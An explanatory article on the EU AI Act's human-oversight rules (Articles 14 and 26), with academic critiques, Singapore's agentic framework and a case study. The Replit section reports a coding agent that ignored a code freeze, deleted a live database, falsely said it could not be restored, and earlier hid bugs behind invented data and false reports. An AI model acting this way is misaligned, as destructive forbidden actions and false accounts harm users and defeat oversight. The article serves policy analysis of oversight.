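Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, not on how much it does on its own.

### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first, under product safety law, covers AI that is a safety component of certain products, or is itself such a product, if an outside body has to assess the product. AI for robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second is through Annex III of the AI Act, which lists uses in eight sensitive areas. Examples on the Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams,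 sorts CVs or rates people's credit.

Most AI systems are on neither route. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, chatbots and deepfakes must meet transparency rules, and anything outside the regulated categories has no obligations. When the Commission was preparing the Act, it estimated that 85% of systems would have none.

Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it can't change what the system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Software that ranks job applicants is still recruitment software even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Act makes exceptions for some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task, but not if they profile people.

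General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. If a company presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the assistant's purpose under the draft guidelines. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising shows the assistant shortlisting job candidates.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

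The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can build these oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. For example, the provider of exam-scoring software could stop the program from releasing marks until a teacher has opened the script, or tell schools to have a teacher re-mark a sample by hand.

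Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do. The examples in the second column are invented.

| Ability | What it could mean for a teacher using exam-scoring software |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems | Knowing that it marks unusual essays badly, and noticing when a whole class fails |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering that a plausible mark is easy to accept |
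| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "72" is a mark or a confidence score |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Marking a script by hand, or changing a mark |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halting it without sending results to half the class |

Providers must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less than a complicated one. The article does not define levels of autonomy or specify which measures suit each. An approval prompt might be enough for a system that makes three decisions a day but would not work for one that makes three hundred an hour.

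It also doesn't require anyone to test whether the oversight works. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", but nobody has to measure how many errors they find. A provider could supply a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and still not know whether teachers notice wrong marks.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

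How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each person misses 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But they may be looking at the same blurred photograph and the same high similarity score. If the second person misses 80% of the false matches that the first missed, 24% still get through (0.3 × 0.8). Hiding the first person's answer from the second would help, but both would still be judging the same blurred photograph.

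The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, since police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 14 is mostly about design, and Article 26 is about the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must:

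- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report the problem if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace
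- tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them

Article 26 usefully adds authority and support to the list in Article 14. A recruiter may see that the software has rejected a good candidate, but she will seldom say so if her manager counts every override as a delay. Article 26 still leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. It does not limit how many decisions one person can review in an hour, and it does not mention breaks or rotation, which Mitchell and her co-authors recommend.

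### Start dates and official guidance

None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the day it took effect, which was six days before the first duties would have begun. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the new dates:

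| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act are already in force, including the bans on certain practices, the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

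The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has already published a guideline on Article 14.

Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, argue that the Act gives limited guidance on how to build effective oversight into a system, and they propose a design for software that rewrites medication instructions in plain language. Automatic checks compare the new text with the prescription, and if the dose differs or a warning is missing, a person has to review the text before the patient sees it. Supervisors also watch for trends, such as reviewers repeatedly correcting the same kind of mistake. The design is more specific than anything in Article 14, but the researchers have not yet tested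 whether their checks flag the texts that people would consider unsafe.

Official thinking about agents is at an even earlier stage, and the European Commission calls its view of them under the Act preliminary. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether it is classed as posing a "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently comply if their behaviour drifts over time in untraceable ways. The paper advises providers to start by listing everything the agent can do to the outside world, including the systems it connects to and the data it moves.

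### A deleted database

Such an inventory might have helped in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit wiped a customer's live database. Replit lets people create software by describing what they want. The customer, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app and posting about it on X.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not allowed to change anything without his permission, but it ran a destructive database command anyway. Fortune reported on 23 July that records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies were lost. The agent's later messages described this as a catastrophic failure and attributed it to panic. They got a lot of attention, but they are generated text and poor evidence of why the command ran.

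The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. But he tried the rollback feature and it worked, as The Register reported on 21 July.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

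A coding agent is not high-risk just because it can delete a database. Writing software is not one of the uses in Annex III, and the high-risk rules would not have applied in 2025. If someone used the agent to build a program that sorts job applicants, the program could be high-risk, and whoever put it on the market would then have a provider's duties. Article 14's list is still useful for working out what went wrong.

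Lemkin was probably already aware of the risk of relying on the agent. Before the deletion, he had complained in public that it was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, so a warning about automation bias would have told him little.

He lacked some of the understanding that the first ability requires. He relied on the freeze to limit what the agent could do, but it was only an instruction. He also had trouble interpreting the agent's output, because a false statement about the rollback looked the same as a true one. An independent record of the available backups, outside the chat, would have shown whether the statement was true.

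It is less clear whether Lemkin had the last two abilities. He could reverse the damage, but for a while he had reason to think he couldn't. He could presumably also stop the agent while it was working, but a stop button does little against a command that finishes in seconds. He had tried to stop the agent in advance with the code freeze, but nothing in the product enforced it. He wrote afterwards that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke his again seconds after he posted this.

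### Limits in words and limits in the system

An instruction such as "change nothing without permission" becomes part of the text from which the language model generates its next action. It makes a forbidden action less likely but can't block one that the model generates anyway.

An enforced limit operates outside the model. If the agent's database account has read-only permission, the database rejects a delete command regardless of what the model was told or how it interpreted the request. Separating the two databases has a similar effect, since an agent with no connection to the live data can't delete it.

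Even a small failure rate matters when an agent takes many actions. Suppose an agent breaks an instruction once in 10,000 actions and takes 500 actions a day (both figures are invented). The user should then expect a breach about every 20 days. Better models will make such failures rarer, but people will probably also give agents more to do.

Enforced limits have drawbacks too. They are imprecise, so a read-only account also blocks small repairs that the user would have been happy to allow. Someone has to think of the limits beforehand and set them up correctly. A preference such as "don't change the tone of the emails" can only be stated in words. It is therefore sensible to use words for preferences and enforced limits for anything that the user could not undo.

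It is unclear whether Article 14 would require an enforced limit for a high-risk agent. The article mentions measures that a provider builds in when feasible, and the separation was evidently feasible, since Replit announced it within days. But a provider may also rely on measures for the deployer to carry out, and could argue that telling customers to keep their own backups was enough. A requirement to be able to stop a system is also weaker than a requirement to prevent its worst actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* takes the stricter view and recommends using controls outside the generative model to minimise an agent's privileges.

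### Does the law ask for more than people can do?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He argues that the policies have two flaws. The first is that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when most of the evidence suggests they can't. People follow bad advice from algorithms, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

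The second flaw is that requiring oversight gives false reassurance if the oversight doesn't work. An agency can buy a doubtful system because a person will check its results, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame that person.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

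He was writing about governments, and before the AI Act was final. But the first part of his criticism fits Article 14 quite well, particularly the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, because people can know about a bias and still be unable to resist it. The low detection rates in Anthropic's trial and in the hidden-defect experiment support him, although neither study involved a high-risk system or an overseer trained for the role.

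*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) can be read as a reply. Its authors come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, and they ask what would have to be true for oversight to reduce risk. They arrive at four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | The command finishes before anyone can stop it |
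| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system and the situation | The prompt does not show which files the program will delete |
| Self-control | The ability to act on their own judgment | The overseer is exhausted after hours of reviews |
| Fitting intentions | A real aim to reduce the risk | The overseer only wants to clear the queue |

(The examples of failure are not from the paper.)

On this view, Green's evidence shows that human oversight often fails under the usual conditions, not that people are incapable of it. Designers and employers can change many of those conditions. Sterz and colleagues group the factors that help or hinder oversight into system design, the individual and the working environment.

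The Act covers these conditions unevenly. Article 14 addresses power and knowledge fairly directly, since it covers the overseer's ability to understand the system, interpret its output, and override or stop it. It does less for self-control, because a warning about automation bias does not reduce fatigue. It does not address the overseer's intentions, and Article 26 does so only indirectly. For example, an employer could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority but pay her by the number of cases she closes, which would give her a reason to rush.

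The reply only partly succeeds, because the conditions may be possible to meet but too expensive. A bank that gave every reviewer enough time to examine each loan might save nothing by using AI. In that case, Sterz and colleagues' conditions would lead to much the same conclusion as Green's argument, that the bank should not count on the reviewers to make the system safe. Green's demand for evidence is also compatible with the four conditions. A company could plant known errors, as some of the experiments did, to test whether its overseers meet the conditions.

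### Certificates for autonomy

Article 14 requires oversight to fit a system's autonomy, so regulators will need a way to tell how autonomous a system is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an "autonomy certificate" that would state the highest of their five levels at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and environment.

1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
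2. An outside body, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate. If not, the developer has to change the agent or the case.
4. If the developer later changes the agent's tools, model or environment, it has to renew the certificate, although a minor update could get a quicker review.

The agent's metadata would include the certificate, so other developers and agents could read it. This could help someone who combines agents from several companies. If every agent waits for an operator to assign work, nothing will happen, and if none ever consults anyone, the group will be hard to steer.

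The certificate would show how often an agent involves its user, but not how dangerous the agent is. The paper itself gives an example of two agents, one that can earn money alone and one that needs a simple approval first. Their risks are similar if the user always approves.

Renewing certificates could also be a heavy burden, because companies update their models often and a single new tool might require another round of tests. Products with adjustable automation would be awkward to certify too. Claude Code can require approval before each edit or bypass nearly all prompts, and a certificate for the maximum level would describe only the second setting. It would be more useful if it also included who can change the setting and whether the agent can do so itself.

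### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary, and applies to organisations that use agents in general instead of a list of high-risk uses. It has four parts:

- **Limit the risks in advance.** Organisations should choose suitable tasks, and restrict the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
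- **Make people meaningfully accountable.** They should decide who is responsible for what, and define the points at which an agent needs a person's approval.
- **Use technical controls.** They should test agents before release, monitor them afterwards, and restrict them to approved services.
- **Help users to act responsibly.** Users should know what the agent can do, and get training where they need it.

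The framework is more concrete than Article 14 about when to involve a person. It suggests requiring human approval when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database unrelated to its job. It also warns about automation bias and recommends that organisations regularly check whether their human oversight still works. Those checks would provide something close to the evidence that Green wanted.

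In the Replit case, the first part would have helped most. An agent with no access to the live database could not have deleted it, even if Lemkin had approved every prompt without reading it. Requiring approval for irreversible actions would have been a second safeguard, and he had a strong reason to refuse.

But a company can ignore a voluntary framework without breaking any rule, whereas violations of the AI Act will carry fines. Singapore's list also leaves the organisation to work out which actions are irreversible, which can depend on details the agent's user never sees. Lemkin's deletion turned out to be reversible because Replit had kept a way to restore the data, but the same command would have been permanent on a system without backups.
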